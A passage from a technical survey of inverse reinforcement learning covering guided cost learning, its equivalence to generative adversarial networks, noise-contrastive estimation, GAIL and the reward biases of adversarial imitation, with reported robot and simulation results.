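(average cost of the demonstrations) + log (average weight of the samples)

As with a fixed sampler, this loss can fall without limit if no sample resembles a demonstration. Finn and colleagues prevent this by adding the demonstrations to the samples. Each demonstration's cost then also appears inside the logarithm with the opposite sign, so lowering that cost reduces the first term but causes an offsetting increase in the second.

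The weights now require the probability of a demonstration, but nobody knows the distribution from which the human drew it. Finn and colleagues fit a single Gaussian trajectory distribution to the demonstrations and use that. A follow-up paper, Finn, Christiano and colleagues (2016), in *A Connection Between Generative Adversarial Networks, Inverse Reinforcement Learning, and Energy-Based Models*, describes the samples as an equal mixture of demonstrations and policy trajectories, with weights

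w(τ) = exp(−c(τ)) / [½p̃(τ) + ½q(τ)]

where p̃ is any rough estimate of the demonstrations' density. One option is the current model itself, exp(−c(τ))/Z. No weight can then exceed 2Z, even for a trajectory that the controller almost never produces, although the calculation needs a running estimate of Z. This choice also makes GCL equivalent to a generative adversarial network, in which a classifier and a generator train against each other.

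### Two penalties on the shape of the cost

A network with 16,000 parameters and a few dozen demonstrations leaves a great deal undetermined. Penalising large parameters, as earlier methods did, is often not enough, because equally large parameters in a network can have very different effects on the cost. Finn and colleagues instead penalise the way the cost changes along a trajectory. Their first penalty applies to demonstrations and samples alike:

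Σ [(c(xₜ₊₁) − c(xₜ)) − (c(xₜ) − c(xₜ₋₁))]²

The penalty is zero when the cost changes at a constant rate. A motion with successive costs 10, 8, 6 and 4 has no penalty, while one with costs 10, 9, 5 and 4 has the same total drop but a penalty of 18. A cost with sudden jumps often indicates overfitting, and it gives a new controller little guidance between the jumps.

The second penalty applies only to demonstrations, and is meant to make the cost fall steadily as the demonstrator approaches the goal:

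Σ [max(0, c(xₜ) − c(xₜ₋₁) − 1)]²

As printed, however, the formula penalises only increases of more than one unit, so a flat cost would incur no penalty. Changing the −1 to +1 would require the cost to drop by at least one unit at every step, which fits the stated purpose better.

Finn and colleagues tested each penalty by removing it on two simulated tasks, with two starting controllers for each. The constant-rate penalty improved the results in all four settings, and without it the arm never got a peg into its hole. The penalty for rising costs helped in three of the four. Both penalties assume steady progress towards a target, as in placing a plate. A cost that must keep falling would suit wiping a table or walking badly, because those tasks don't involve such progress. Gleave and Toyer similarly describe the network design and the penalties as particularly well suited to the goal-reaching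 tasks in the experiments. They also regard these additions, together with the demonstrations in the sampler, as necessary to make GCL work in practice. The results below therefore support the method as a whole, but they can't show how much of the success comes from adapting the sampler alone.

### Tests in simulation

The three simulated tasks were steering a point around obstacles in a plane, reaching past obstacles with a three-joint arm, and inserting a peg into a hole with a seven-joint arm. The peg task has 26 state variables and involves contact between the peg and the table. The demonstrations, at least twenty for each task, came from a policy trained on a known cost function. Finn and colleagues compared GCL with relative entropy IRL and with the path integral method of Kalakrishnan and colleagues. They extended both methods to neural-network costs and ran them on fixed samples,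 either from random movements or from a controller fitted to the demonstrations.

GCL generally learned harder tasks than the two older methods. More samples mostly did not help those methods, as expected, because every extra sample came from the same unsuitable distribution. The sample counts favoured the older methods, because GCL's count covered training both the cost and the controller, while theirs left out the samples used to train a controller on the finished cost. However, the demonstrator had learned its policy with the same Levine and Abbeel method that GCL uses to improve its sampler, which probably made the demonstrations easier for GCL to reproduce than human ones.

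A separate test checked whether GCL recovers a known distribution. Finn and colleagues drew 40 demonstrations from four linear-Gaussian trajectory distributions, in which a point mass travels to the origin from different starting positions. They then measured the relative entropy between GCL's trajectories and the true distribution, summed over 100 time steps:

| Version of GCL | Result |
|---|---|
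| True probabilities for the demonstrations | Divergence 230.66 |
| Probabilities estimated with a Gaussian | Divergence 272.71 |
| No importance weights | Similar mean, variance much too large |
| No entropy bonus for the controller | Similar mean, variance zero |

The last row matches the theory's prediction, since a controller that minimizes a fixed cost gains nothing by adding noise. The third row is evidence against the path integral methods, which omit the weights. Estimating the demonstrations' density increased the divergence by only 18%, but these demonstrations really were Gaussian around each starting position, and human demonstrations may not be.

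Finn and colleagues describe the first result as very close to the true distribution, which seems generous. A divergence of 230.66 over 100 steps is about 2.3 per step. For a single Gaussian variable with the correct variance, that corresponds to a mean that is off by more than two standard deviations. The comparison between the rows is more informative than the absolute figures. It supports using weights and the entropy bonus, but it doesn't establish that GCL recovers a distribution accurately, even on an easy problem.

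### Placing a dish and pouring almonds

The physical experiments used one arm of a PR2, a two-armed research robot. The arm's seven joints received torque commands twenty times a second for five seconds. People demonstrated both tasks by moving the arm by hand, which removes the advantage of an artificial demonstrator. Finn and colleagues compared GCL with relative entropy IRL, the stronger of the two older methods in simulation. Both methods used the same network and penalties, and both began with a controller that roughly followed the average demonstration.

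In the first task, the robot had to place a plate in a particular slot of a dish rack. The twenty demonstrations covered nine positions along a 43-centimetre rack, and the robot trained on a tenth position between them. A trial succeeded if the plate ended in the right slot unbroken. The task is hard to specify by hand. When the researchers tried to write a cost function for it, the robot moved fast and too aggressively and cracked a plate during learning. Relative entropy IRL succeeded in none of its trials after 100 sampled trajectories, while GCL succeeded in all of them after 90.

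The second task was to pour almonds from one cup into another. The researchers gave thirty demonstrations, each with the target cup in a different place. The robot could locate the cup only through its camera, using visual features that a separate network had learned from the demonstration images. Success was the percentage of 15 almonds that ended up in the target cup, averaged over two test positions. Relative entropy IRL reached 10% and GCL reached 84.7%. GCL used 75 samples for one position and 130 for the other, while relative entropy IRL used 150 for each. A version of GCL whose cost was a simple quadratic function of the state got no almonds into the cup, so this task needed the neural network as well as the adaptive sampler.

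These figures describe the controllers that GCL trained along with the cost. To test the cost itself, Finn and colleagues froze it and trained new controllers on it. The new controllers again succeeded every time with the dish, including at other positions in the rack, but scored only 34% with the almonds.

The gap between 84.7% and 34% matters a great deal for a method meant to infer a reward. The first controller was trained on a cost that changed as it learned. Whenever it picked up a bad motion that the current cost failed to penalise, the next batch of samples contained that motion, and the update raised the motion's cost. A new controller trained on the frozen cost gets no such correction. It may also reach regions that no sample has covered, since the original training started close to the demonstrations and moved in small steps. Finn and colleagues call such costs *local*, meaning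 that they explain the demonstrations near the sampled trajectories but may be misleading elsewhere.

Another reason, they suggest, is that training the cost and the controller together at the new cup position exposes the algorithm to variation between instances of the task, and thirty demonstrations cover only a small part of that variation. On their hardest tasks, repeating the joint training for each new instance usually worked better than learning a cost once and reusing it. They propose training on several instances in turn until the cost generalizes better, but leave this to future work. In the meantime, they say, one can keep the controller and discard the cost.

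That can get a robot to pour almonds, but it gives up the reusable reward that is the main attraction of IRL. None of the fixed-sampler methods learned a good global cost for these tasks either. The dish result shows that a method with an adaptive sampler can learn a reusable cost, at least when the new positions lie among the demonstrated ones and the cost function takes the gripper's position relative to the target as a direct input.

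### Planners as samplers

*Learning Reward Models for Cooperative Trajectory Planning with Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Kurzer, Bitzer and Zöllner, 2022) replaces GCL's linear-Gaussian controllers with a different sampler, Monte Carlo tree search. This planner simulates many continuations from the current state and estimates the total reward Q that follows each action. Finding a good action for one state is usually much easier than learning a policy for all states. The planner also adapts immediately to a new reward, so the sampler needs no separate training.

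To turn the planner into a sampler with known probabilities, Kurzer and colleagues choose each action at random with probability

π(a | s) = exp(κQ(s, a)) / Σ exp(κQ(s, a′)), summed over the explored actions a′

where κ is a constant that they tune by hand. The probability of a trajectory is the product of these terms, and the importance weights follow as in GCL. One approximation remains. The planner explores only some of the continuous range of actions, and the formula leaves out the chance that it explored a given action in the first place.

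Kurzer and colleagues tested the method on six traffic scenarios, such as merging into moving traffic, with 50 expert trajectories for each. The baseline was a reward function they had tuned by hand over many days. Cars using the learned rewards reached their desired speed in 46% more of the cases than with the baseline, and their desired lane in 5% fewer. A neural-network reward brought the trajectories 1.06 metres closer to the expert's on average, and a linear reward 0.39 metres closer. Neither converged fully. The average distance to the nearest expert trajectories stalled at 1.30 metres for the network and 1.98 for the linear reward, and the researchers suggest that a larger model might help. In one scenario the linear reward raised the collision rate by five percentage points. The expert trajectories came from the researchers' own planner, so the experiment does not yet support their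 hope that recordings of human drivers could replace hand-tuned rewards.

Mehrdad, Meduri and Righetti (2025), in *Cost Function Estimation Using Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Minimal Observations*, generate each sample by solving an optimal control problem. They also adjust how much each sample contributes to the estimate of Z, so they don't need a large set of samples.

Ghanem, Howell and colleagues (2025), in *Recursive Deep Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, use a planner that simulates many noisy action sequences at every time step and averages them, with more weight on the cheaper ones. They want to update the cost after every single demonstration, which the logarithm in GCL's loss prevents because it ties all the samples together. They therefore replace the logarithm of the average weight with the average of the logarithms. The importance weights then drop out, and the loss reduces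 to

(average cost of the demonstrations) − (average cost of the samples)

Ghanem and colleagues prove that, up to a constant, this simpler loss is an upper bound on GCL's loss if costs and sampling probabilities stay within fixed limits. The bound can be loose. For the 1,000 trajectories under uniform sampling, it only guarantees that log Z is at most 5.6, while the true value is 2.3. But when the sampler matches the model, the simpler loss has exactly the right gradient because all the weights are equal.

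Their experiments also compare GCL with GAIL and AIRL in an unusual setup where every method used the same planner as its sampler and learned from a single expert trajectory. On a simulated one-legged hopping robot, GCL reached 0.69 of the expert's reward, averaged over training, while GAIL and AIRL both reached 0.71. On this task and the three others in the comparison, the differences between methods were smaller than the variation between runs, so the choice among the three objectives made little measurable difference when the sampler was the same.

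## Why this joint training is a generative adversarial network

GCL's cost update lowers the cost of demonstrations relative to samples, and its controller update then trains the controller to produce lower-cost samples. Generative adversarial networks (GANs), developed separately for image generation, alternate between two updates in a similar way. In the 2016 follow-up to GCL, Finn, Christiano and colleagues proved that the two procedures are equivalent after one change to the GAN's classifier.

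### Generator and discriminator

A *generative adversarial network* (GAN) is a pair of neural networks that together learn to produce samples resembling a dataset, such as photographs of faces. Goodfellow, Pouget-Abadie and colleagues (2014), in *Generative Adversarial Nets*, introduced the idea. The *generator* turns random noise into a sample. The *discriminator* D takes a sample and outputs the probability that it came from the data. Let p be the distribution of the data and q that of the generator's samples. The discriminator's training minimises the usual loss of a classifier:

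L_D = −(average of log D under p) − (average of log(1 − D) under q)

For a fixed generator, we can find the best discriminator one sample at a time. A sample x contributes −p(x) log D(x) − q(x) log(1 − D(x)) to the loss, and setting the derivative to zero gives

D*(x) = p(x) / (p(x) + q(x))

The generator is trained to raise the discriminator's loss. Against the best discriminator, D*, the loss is at most log 4, and it reaches that value only when q equals p, in which case D* is ½ everywhere. This argument assumes that both networks can represent any function. For real neural networks, the classical conditions for convergence fail (*Mathematical Programming in Machine Learning and Artificial Intelligence*, 2026).

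The most direct loss for the generator is the average of log(1 − D) over its own samples. Early in training, D is close to zero on all of them, and this loss gives almost no gradient. Goodfellow and colleagues therefore suggested minimising −log D instead, which has the same equilibrium and a much stronger gradient at the start. Finn and colleagues add the two:

L_G = average of [log(1 − D) − log D] under q

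### Filling in the sampler's density

The generator of an ordinary GAN can produce an image but can't report how probable that image was. For a robot's policy, this probability is easy to compute. In the formula for D*, only p is then unknown, and Finn and colleagues put the maximum-entropy model in its place:

D(τ) = [exp(−c(τ))/Z] / [exp(−c(τ))/Z + q(τ)]

Training adjusts both the cost and Z, which is now a single free number. The formula is simpler in terms of log-odds:

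log [D(τ) / (1 − D(τ))] = −c(τ) − log Z − log q(τ)

In code, a network outputs −c, a trainable constant represents −log Z, and the program subtracts log q from their sum before converting the result to a probability.

An ordinary discriminator has to learn log(p/q), which changes whenever the generator does. The modified discriminator uses the known value of log q, so it is optimal when exp(−c)/Z equals p, whatever the sampler. For the earlier arm with 1,000 possible trajectories, suppose the expert follows the maximum-entropy model with a cost of 0 for placing the plate and 10 for dropping it. The table compares a trajectory that places the plate with one that drops it, under the optimal discriminator.

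| Sampler | D for a good trajectory | D for a bad trajectory | Difference in log-odds | Difference in recovered cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform | 99% | 0.5% | 10 | 10 |
| Half its mass on the good ones | 67% | 0.9% | 5.4 | 10 |
| Same distribution as the expert | 50% | 50% | 0 | 10 |

As the sampler improves, an ordinary discriminator loses the information that separates a placed plate from a dropped one, whereas the cost inside the modified discriminator stays the same. This independence from the sampler holds only at the optimum, with unlimited data. Finn and colleagues expected it to make training more stable, but they did not test this.

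### The proof

The proof shows that training this discriminator and its generator performs GCL's updates. It has separate parts for Z, the cost and the policy. The parts for Z and the cost below are shorter than the published versions. They use the fact that the derivative of the classifier's loss with respect to the log-odds is −(1 − D) on a demonstration and D on a sample.

**Z estimates the partition function.** Raising log Z lowers all the log-odds by the same amount. The loss is therefore at its minimum when the average of 1 − D over the demonstrations equals the average of D over the samples:

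(average of D under p) + (average of D under q) = 1

Let μ be the equal mixture of demonstrations and samples. Inserting the formula for D and multiplying by Z gives

Z = average of w under μ, with w(τ) = exp(−c(τ)) / [½exp(−c(τ))/Z + ½q(τ)]

These are GCL's importance weights, with the current model as the estimate of the demonstrations' density.

**The cost follows the IRL gradient.** Raising the cost of a trajectory lowers its log-odds, so

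∇L_D = (average of (1 − D)∇c under p) − (average of D∇c under q)

= (average of ∇c under p) − 2 · (average of D∇c under μ)

The weight w equals 2ZD, and Z is the average of w. The last term is therefore the average of w∇c divided by the average of w, which is the importance-sampling estimate of the model's average of ∇c. This leaves the demonstrations' average of ∇c minus the model's, as in maximum-entropy IRL, but with the sign reversed because L_D is a loss to minimise rather than a likelihood to maximise.

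**The policy minimises cost minus entropy.** The generator's loss is the average of the negative log-odds under q:

L_G = (average of c under q) + (average of log q under q) + log Z

The middle term is the negative entropy of q, and log Z is constant while the policy trains, so the generator's loss equals the objective of GCL's sampler up to a constant. This result requires the sum of the two generator losses.

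### What the equivalence covers

The proof requires a sampler with a computable density and importance weights that use the current model for the demonstrations' density. It also holds these weights constant when differentiating the IRL objective. GCL's robot experiments used a fitted Gaussian for the demonstrations' density and kept trajectories from older controllers, so the theorem describes an algorithm closely related to the one used in those experiments, but not identical to it.

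The discriminator judges whole trajectories. As in relative entropy IRL, unknown transition probabilities cancel, but the trajectory model's excessive optimism about risky actions remains.

The gradient in the proof is also GCL's estimate of the maximum-entropy gradient, and this estimate can differ from the exact value. Half the trajectories in the mixture come from the expert, but the weights are computed as if that half came from the current model. Suppose the arm's cost is still zero everywhere, so that the true Z is 1,000, and half the sampler's mass is on the good trajectories. The discriminator's loss is then lowest when Z is about 39. With the earlier tilts of 2 and 30 degrees, the exact gradient for the tilt weight is −27.6 and the discriminator's is −13.7, so the discriminator's step is in the right direction but about half as long as it should be.

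When the sampler matches the current model exactly, Z is correct and the gradient is half the true gradient. Goodfellow (2014), in *On distinguishability criteria for estimating generative models*, had already proved this for a classifier whose comparison samples come from a fresh copy of the model at every step. Gleave and Toyer derive the same factor for a classifier of single state-action pairs. This constant factor is harmless because doubling the step size corrects for it.

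The 2016 paper reports no experiments, but it claims a practical lesson for GANs, that adversarial training can produce better samples even when one could fit the generator directly by maximum likelihood. Suppose demonstrators move the plate around an obstacle, half of them to the left and half to the right, and the policy can represent only one bell-shaped distribution of paths. Maximum likelihood centres that distribution between the two routes, so the arm hits the obstacle. Minimising KL(q‖p) instead favours a single route, provided the cost function is flexible enough to represent both. The argument is plausible, but the evidence for it comes from earlier imitation experiments. Gleave and Toyer report that the trajectory-level method performed poorly in later tests.

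### Noise-contrastive estimation

If we keep the modified discriminator but never update the sampler, we get an older method, noise-contrastive estimation. In *Noise-Contrastive Estimation of Unnormalized Statistical Models, with Applications to Natural Image Statistics*, Gutmann and Hyvärinen (2012) fit a model by training it to distinguish data from artificial noise with a known density. When there is as much noise as data, the classifier has the form p/(p + q), with the model in place of p and the noise density as q. *f-GAN* (2016) describes noise-contrastive estimation as a GAN with a fixed generator, in which the discriminator learns the data distribution.

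The method treats the normalising constant Z as one more parameter to learn. Maximum likelihood can't do this, because making Z smaller would raise the probability of every demonstration without limit. In the classification problem, a Z that is too small also raises the estimated probability that noise samples are data, which increases the loss. Gutmann and Hyvärinen prove that with unlimited data the best unrestricted model is correctly normalised, even though the method doesn't impose normalisation as a constraint. The proof requires the noise to have positive probability wherever the data do.

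The choice of noise affects how much data the method needs. For models that are already normalised, noise with the same distribution as the data gives twice the error variance of maximum likelihood if there is one noise sample per data point, and 1.1 times if there are ten. Noise that is very different from the data makes the classification too easy, the same weakness Uchibe reported for his baseline data. Goodfellow and colleagues add that with fixed noise, learning slows dramatically once the model approximately fits even a few of the variables. Updating the sampler keeps the classification difficult.

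But the most difficult comparison isn't necessarily the most informative. Chehab, Gramfort and Hyvärinen (2022), in *The Optimal Noise in Noise-Contrastive Learning Is Not What You Think*, calculated which noise gives the smallest error for a given number of samples. To estimate the variance of a Gaussian centred at zero, the best Gaussian noise has 3.84 times the variance of the data. When noise samples vastly outnumber data, the best noise distribution is proportional to

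p(x) · (size of the gradient of log p(x) with respect to the parameters)

This formula puts more samples where a change in the parameters would alter the probability most. It agrees with the earlier finding that a sampler that drops some plates can estimate the tilt gradient better than one that matches the model. Chehab and colleagues assume normalised models and large samples, so their results don't determine which sampler to use for a robot. But the results are evidence against the common assumption that a generator is statistically ideal when its samples are indistinguishable from the data. Such a generator is still the goal if the training is also meant to produce a policy.

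### Energy-based models

The maximum-entropy model is an *energy-based model*, a type of model that assigns each sample x an energy E(x) and a probability exp(−E(x))/Z. In IRL the energy is the cost. Energy-based models are hard to train because Z is hard to compute. A common solution is Markov chain Monte Carlo, which produces samples through a long series of random changes that favour low energy. If low-energy samples form separate groups, the chain can take an extremely long time to move between them. For the arm, a chain that starts with a path to the left of the obstacle must pass through many high-cost paths before it reaches a low-cost one on the right.

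A trained generator can replace the chain and produce each sample directly. Kim and Bengio used this approach for images in 2016, but they could not compute their generator's density, so they omitted the importance weights. Their estimate of Z is therefore biased until the generator matches the model. Including the density gives an unbiased estimate without any assumption about the generator, as Finn and colleagues say, if the density of the data is also known. If the current model's density is used in place of the data's, the estimate can be far off, as in the example above, where it was 39 instead of 1,000. This bias disappears once the model matches the data, so training can still have the right end point.

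### When a discriminator keeps density information

In the earlier table, the ordinary discriminator became useless as the sampler approached the expert. *Calibrating Energy-Based Generative Adversarial Networks* (Dai, Almahairi and colleagues, 2017) explains why this has to happen. If the generator matched the data distribution but the discriminator still scored some samples higher than others, the generator's only training signal would push it towards the higher-scoring samples and away from the data distribution. The generator can stay at the data distribution only if the discriminator gives every sample in the data the same score.

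They therefore add a second signal for the generator, K(q). The discriminator chooses a cost c to maximise the following expression, and the generator chooses q to minimise it:

(average of c under q) − (average of c under p) + K(q)

If K is minus the entropy, moving a little probability from one sample to another changes the generator's objective in proportion to the difference in c + log q. No such move helps at the equilibrium, so c + log q must be constant. Since q also equals p there,

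c(x) = −log p(x) + constant

The cost thus retains all the relative probabilities in the data. If K is half the sum of squared probabilities, the cost becomes −p(x) plus a constant. If K is constant, the cost is the same wherever the data have nonzero probability. For samples with zero probability in the data, the cost also includes an undetermined term.

Adding an entropy bonus to an ordinary GAN does not have this effect. The bonus does not involve D, so the best discriminator for a given generator is still p/(p + q), which is ½ everywhere when the two distributions match. The discriminator of Finn and colleagues stores log q separately from the cost, so although its output is also ½ everywhere at equilibrium, the cost still equals −log p up to a constant.

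Dai and colleagues tested their theory on three artificial two-dimensional datasets. An ordinary GAN, a version of their method without the entropy term and two versions with it all produced excellent samples. The two versions with the entropy term learned costs that reflected the density of the data, while the other two models learned flat costs. The generators' density could not be computed, so the versions with the entropy term used different approximations of it, which affected the costs they learned. On a mixture of two clusters with 90% and 10% of the data, one approximation gave the rarer cluster the lower cost, while the other produced a cost very close to the true energy.

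They also trained models on images of the handwritten digit 1 and ranked 1,000 images, half real and half generated, by cost. With the entropy term, the lowest-cost images resembled the average training image, and the highest-cost images were strongly rotated or had extreme stroke thickness. The other models showed no such clear pattern. The comparison relied on visual inspection, but together with the artificial data it is good evidence that the quality of a generator's samples is a poor guide to whether its discriminator contains a usable cost. The entropy term is easier to handle when the policy's action probabilities are known, because log q can then be computed for each sampled trajectory instead of approximated.

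## Matching the expert's behaviour without keeping a reward

An engineer who only wants the arm to stack plates as the demonstrator does has no use for the cost function once the controller works. Ho and Ermon (2016) start from this observation in *Generative Adversarial Imitation Learning*. Since researchers often judge an IRL algorithm by the policy that its cost function produces, they ask why one should learn a cost function at all, when doing so takes a lot of computation and still leaves a reinforcement learning problem to solve.

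The most direct alternative is *behavioural cloning*, which uses supervised learning to predict the expert's action from the state. But a small error takes the arm to a state slightly outside the demonstrations, where its next action is likely to be worse, and the errors compound. IRL avoids this because it scores whole trajectories. Ho and Ermon wanted a method that learns a policy directly but still avoids compounding errors, so they worked out which policy IRL followed by reinforcement learning would produce.

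### From policies to occupancy measures

The *occupancy measure* of a policy records how often it visits each state and action, with later visits discounted:

ρ(s, a) = π(a | s) · Σ γᵗ P(state at time t is s), summed over t

Suppose the plate is either away from the rack or above its slot. When the plate is away from the rack, the arm can only move it over the slot. Once it is above the slot, the arm can lower it, which ends the task, or move it back. The expert moves the plate over the slot and lowers it. With γ = 0.99, the expert's occupancy is 1 for "over", 0.99 for "lower" and 0 for "back". For an arm that moves the plate back once before lowering it, the corresponding occupancies are 1.98, 0.97 and 0.99.

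A policy's expected total cost is the sum of ρ(s, a)c(s, a), which is linear in the occupancy measure ρ. Each occupancy measure belongs to exactly one policy, because dividing ρ(s, a) by the state's total gives the action probabilities. The possible occupancy measures form a convex set, defined by linear equations that balance the flow into and out of each state. A search over policies can therefore be rewritten as a convex problem over occupancy measures.

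### Inverse reinforcement learning as matching

Let ψ(c) be a convex penalty on costs and H(π) the policy's causal entropy. IRL chooses the cost that solves

max over c of [−ψ(c) + min over π of (Σ ρ_π c − H(π)) − Σ ρ_E c]

where ρ_π and ρ_E are the occupancies of the policy and the expert. The solution makes the expert cheap compared with the best alternative policy. Reinforcement learning then trains a policy on that cost.

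Ho and Ermon swap the maximum and the minimum, which convexity allows. For a fixed policy, the best cost then gives

ψ*(ρ_π − ρ_E) = max over c of [Σ (ρ_π − ρ_E)c − ψ(c)]

so the policy that comes out of both stages is the one that minimises

ψ*(ρ_π − ρ_E) − H(π)

The cost no longer appears in the problem, but the penalty ψ remains and determines how to measure the distance between the two occupancy measures.

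With no penalty, the match has to be exact. If the policy visited any state-action pair more often than the expert, the maximisation could raise that pair's cost without limit. The costs act as Lagrange multipliers that enforce equality, with one for each state-action pair. Gleave and Toyer derive the reward weights of maximum causal entropy IRL in the same way, with one multiplier for each feature. But with only twenty demonstrations, exact matching is a poor goal because it would forbid every state-action pair they don't contain.

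A stricter penalty allows only weighted sums of a few features as costs. If the squares of the weights add up to at most one, ψ* is the Euclidean distance between the average features of the policy and the expert, the quantity used in Abbeel and Ng's 2004 method. Such methods scale to large problems, but a policy can match the expert's average features without resembling the expert unless some allowed cost explains the expert's behaviour.

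### The GAIL algorithm

Ho and Ermon's own penalty allows any cost that is negative everywhere, so one can write the cost as c = log(1 − D) with D between 0 and 1. The penalty is then the expert's average of −log D − log(1 − D). Inserting it into the formula for ψ* cancels the expert's log(1 − D) terms and leaves

ψ* = max over D of [(average of log D under ρ_E) + (average of log(1 − D) under ρ_π)]

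This is the discriminator's objective in a generative adversarial network, applied to single state-action pairs. Up to a constant, its maximum is the *Jensen–Shannon divergence*, the sum of the relative entropies from each occupancy measure to the equal mixture of the two. The divergence is zero only when the two occupancy measures are equal.

Generative adversarial imitation learning (GAIL) repeats three steps:

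1. Run the current policy and record its states and actions.
2. Train the discriminator for one step to separate them from the expert's.
3. Improve the policy for one step with −log(1 − D) as the reward.

The third step uses trust region policy optimisation (TRPO), a reinforcement learning method that limits how far each update can change the policy. Ho and Ermon use D for the probability that a sample came from the policy, so the formulas above reverse their labels. GAIL doesn't need importance weights, an estimate of Z or a sampling density. Because its derivation uses causal entropy, GAIL also avoids the trajectory model's tendency to overestimate the value of risky actions.

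### Tests against behavioural cloning

Ho and Ermon tested GAIL on nine simulated control tasks, using demonstrations from experts they had trained on the true costs. Each demonstration contained about 50 state-action pairs. The table shows average scores on six of the tasks, where higher is better.

| Task | Demonstrations | Cloning | GAIL | Expert |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper (one-legged robot) | 4 | 51 | 3,614 | 3,571 |
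| | 25 | 3,384 | 3,561 | 3,571 |
| HalfCheetah (two-legged runner) | 4 | −494 | 4,516 | 4,463 |
| | 25 | 3,719 | 4,840 | 4,463 |
| Walker (two-legged walker) | 4 | 32 | 4,878 | 6,717 |
| | 25 | 1,599 | 6,832 | 6,717 |
| Ant (four-legged robot) | 4 | 1,612 | 3,187 | 4,228 |
| | 25 | 3,236 | 4,133 | 4,228 |
| Humanoid | 80 | 1,397 | 10,201 | 9,575 |
| | 240 | 5,661 | 10,362 | 9,575 |
| Reacher (arm reaching a target) | 4 | −11 | −67 | −4 |
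| | 18 | −5 | −8 | −4 |

GAIL has a large advantage on the walking and running tasks, especially with few demonstrations. The exception is Reacher, where GAIL with four demonstrations scored worse than random actions, which average −43. An entropy bonus raised its score to −32, a statistically significant gain, but GAIL still scored well below cloning.

On the three simplest tasks (balancing a pole, swinging up a two-link pendulum and driving a car out of a valley), GAIL beat cloning with every number of demonstrations. In Ho and Ermon's results, one of the two feature-based methods they tested was marginally ahead of GAIL in four of the twelve settings, although they write that GAIL always beat both.

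The choice of data favoured GAIL over cloning. Ho and Ermon kept only one step in twenty from each recorded trajectory, and *Discriminator-Actor-Critic* (Kostrikov, Agrawal and colleagues, 2018) reports that cloning is competitive with GAIL on complete trajectories. The evidence for GAIL is therefore strongest when expert data are sparse. The scores on the five walking and running tasks are also uncertain, because each comes from a single trained policy. On Walker, for instance, cloning scored 5,947 with 11 demonstrations but only 1,264 with 18.

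GAIL needs few demonstrations, but its training took 25 million simulator steps for most of the walking tasks and 75 million for Humanoid, comparable to what the experts needed to learn from the true cost function. Guided cost learning needed only about a hundred attempts per task on a real robot arm, but its local linear models of the dynamics would suit a running robot less well.

### What the discriminator measures

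As in any generative adversarial network, the best discriminator is D = ρ_E/(ρ_E + ρ_π), so its log-odds are

log [D / (1 − D)] = log(ρ_E / ρ_π)

If "lower the plate" makes up half of the expert's recorded steps and a quarter of the policy's, the discriminator's log-odds for that action are log 2, or 0.69. Once the policy lowers the plate as often as the expert does, the log-odds fall to zero. The same happens for every other state and action that the expert visits, so when the policy succeeds, the discriminator outputs ½ throughout the demonstrated region, and the data do not determine its output elsewhere.

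The discriminator therefore measures what the current policy does too rarely or too often, rather than what the expert values. An action that the expert strongly prefers gets no bonus once the policy has learned it. The discriminator of Finn and colleagues avoids this by including the policy's density as a separate term, which GAIL's discriminator lacks. With an entropy bonus, the policy does not quite match the expert, so the discriminator still slightly reflects the expert's preferences, but Ho and Ermon used such a bonus only on Reacher.

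### Three reward signals and their biases

The policy can receive any of three rewards from the same discriminator. The table gives their values for a pair that is one-ninth as common in the expert's data as in the policy's, equally common in both, or nine times as common in the expert's.

| ρ_E / ρ_π | D | log D | −log(1 − D) | log D − log(1 − D) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1/9 | 0.1 | −2.30 | 0.11 | −2.20 |
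| 1 | 0.5 | −0.69 | 0.69 | 0 |
| 9 | 0.9 | −0.11 | 2.30 | 2.20 |

Papers differ on which of these rewards GAIL uses. *A Divergence Minimization Perspective on Imitation Learning Methods* (Ghasemipour, Zemel and Gu, 2019) gives it as log D, whereas Ho and Ermon's cost corresponds to a reward of −log(1 − D). AIRL uses log D − log(1 − D). All three rank state-action pairs in the same order, but they differ in sign, which matters whenever the policy can influence how long an episode lasts. Most implementations give zero reward after an episode ends, so the alternative to continuing is a reward of zero.

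The reward −log(1 − D) is never negative, so it favours longer episodes. Kostrikov and colleagues show this in a task with the same structure as the two-state plate example. Suppose the policy moves back once before lowering the plate. Half of its steps are then "over", a quarter "back" and a quarter "lower", while the expert's are half "over" and half "lower". The best discriminator gives D = ½ for "over", 0 for "back" and ⅔ for "lower", so the rewards are 0.69, 0 and 1.10. With γ = 0.99, the expert's direct route has a discounted return of 1.78 and the detour has 2.44. The discriminator correctly identifies "back" as something the expert never does, but the policy still gains by doing it because it can then collect the reward for "over" twice.

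log D has the opposite bias. Consider Hopper, where an episode ends when the robot falls. If D is ½ everywhere, each step costs 0.69. Hopping forever then earns −69 in total, and falling after ten steps earns −6.6, so the robot does best by falling immediately. The difference of the two signals has no such bias once the policy matches the expert. Early in training, though, the discriminator easily recognises the policy's samples and most rewards are negative, so here too the policy often learns to end the episode.

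The bias can also be mistaken for successful imitation. On Hopper, Kostrikov and colleagues replaced GAIL's discriminator with a constant output of 0.5, which gives a reward of 0.69 at every step and uses no demonstrations. The resulting policy scored about 1,000, roughly a third of the expert's score and more than behavioural cloning achieved. A good score on a task that rewards staying upright is therefore weak evidence that the discriminator has learned anything about the expert.

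*Discriminator-Actor-Critic* corrects this by treating the end of an episode as a state with its own learned reward. It adds an input that marks this state and appends one transition from the state to itself to every finished trajectory, expert or policy. The policy then receives the state's reward for all the remaining time. In the plate example, D becomes 5/11 for "over" and 5/8 for both "lower" and the end state. Even with the always-positive signal, the direct route now has a return of 97.7 and the detour 96.4, because finishing early leaves more time in the end state, where the reward is high. On Hopper, a good expert rarely falls, so the end state gets a low score and the policy no longer benefits from falling.

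Kostrikov and colleagues tested this on a simulated Kuka robot arm that had to reach a block as quickly as possible or push one block against another. With 600 demonstrations that people recorded in virtual reality, a policy trained with −log(1 − D) and no end state failed completely, while Discriminator-Actor-Critic learned quickly.

The method also needs, on average, a tenth as much practice, because it reuses stored samples from earlier policies. In principle, these samples need importance weights, as in guided cost learning. Kostrikov and colleagues left the weights out because the densities are hard to estimate, and found that training worked anyway. Without the weights, the log-odds compare the expert with a mixture of past policies instead of with the current policy.

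### Other measures of distance

Other penalties ψ give other ways to measure the mismatch. An *f-divergence* averages a convex function f of the density ratio:

D_f(ρ_E‖ρ_π) = average of f(ρ_E/ρ_π) under ρ_π, with f(1) = 0

Ghasemipour and colleagues built a general algorithm on this formula, called f-MAX, in which a discriminator estimates the ratio and the choice of f determines the reward. They also proposed FAIRL, a separate method for one divergence that f-MAX can't handle. With h for the log-odds, the main cases are:

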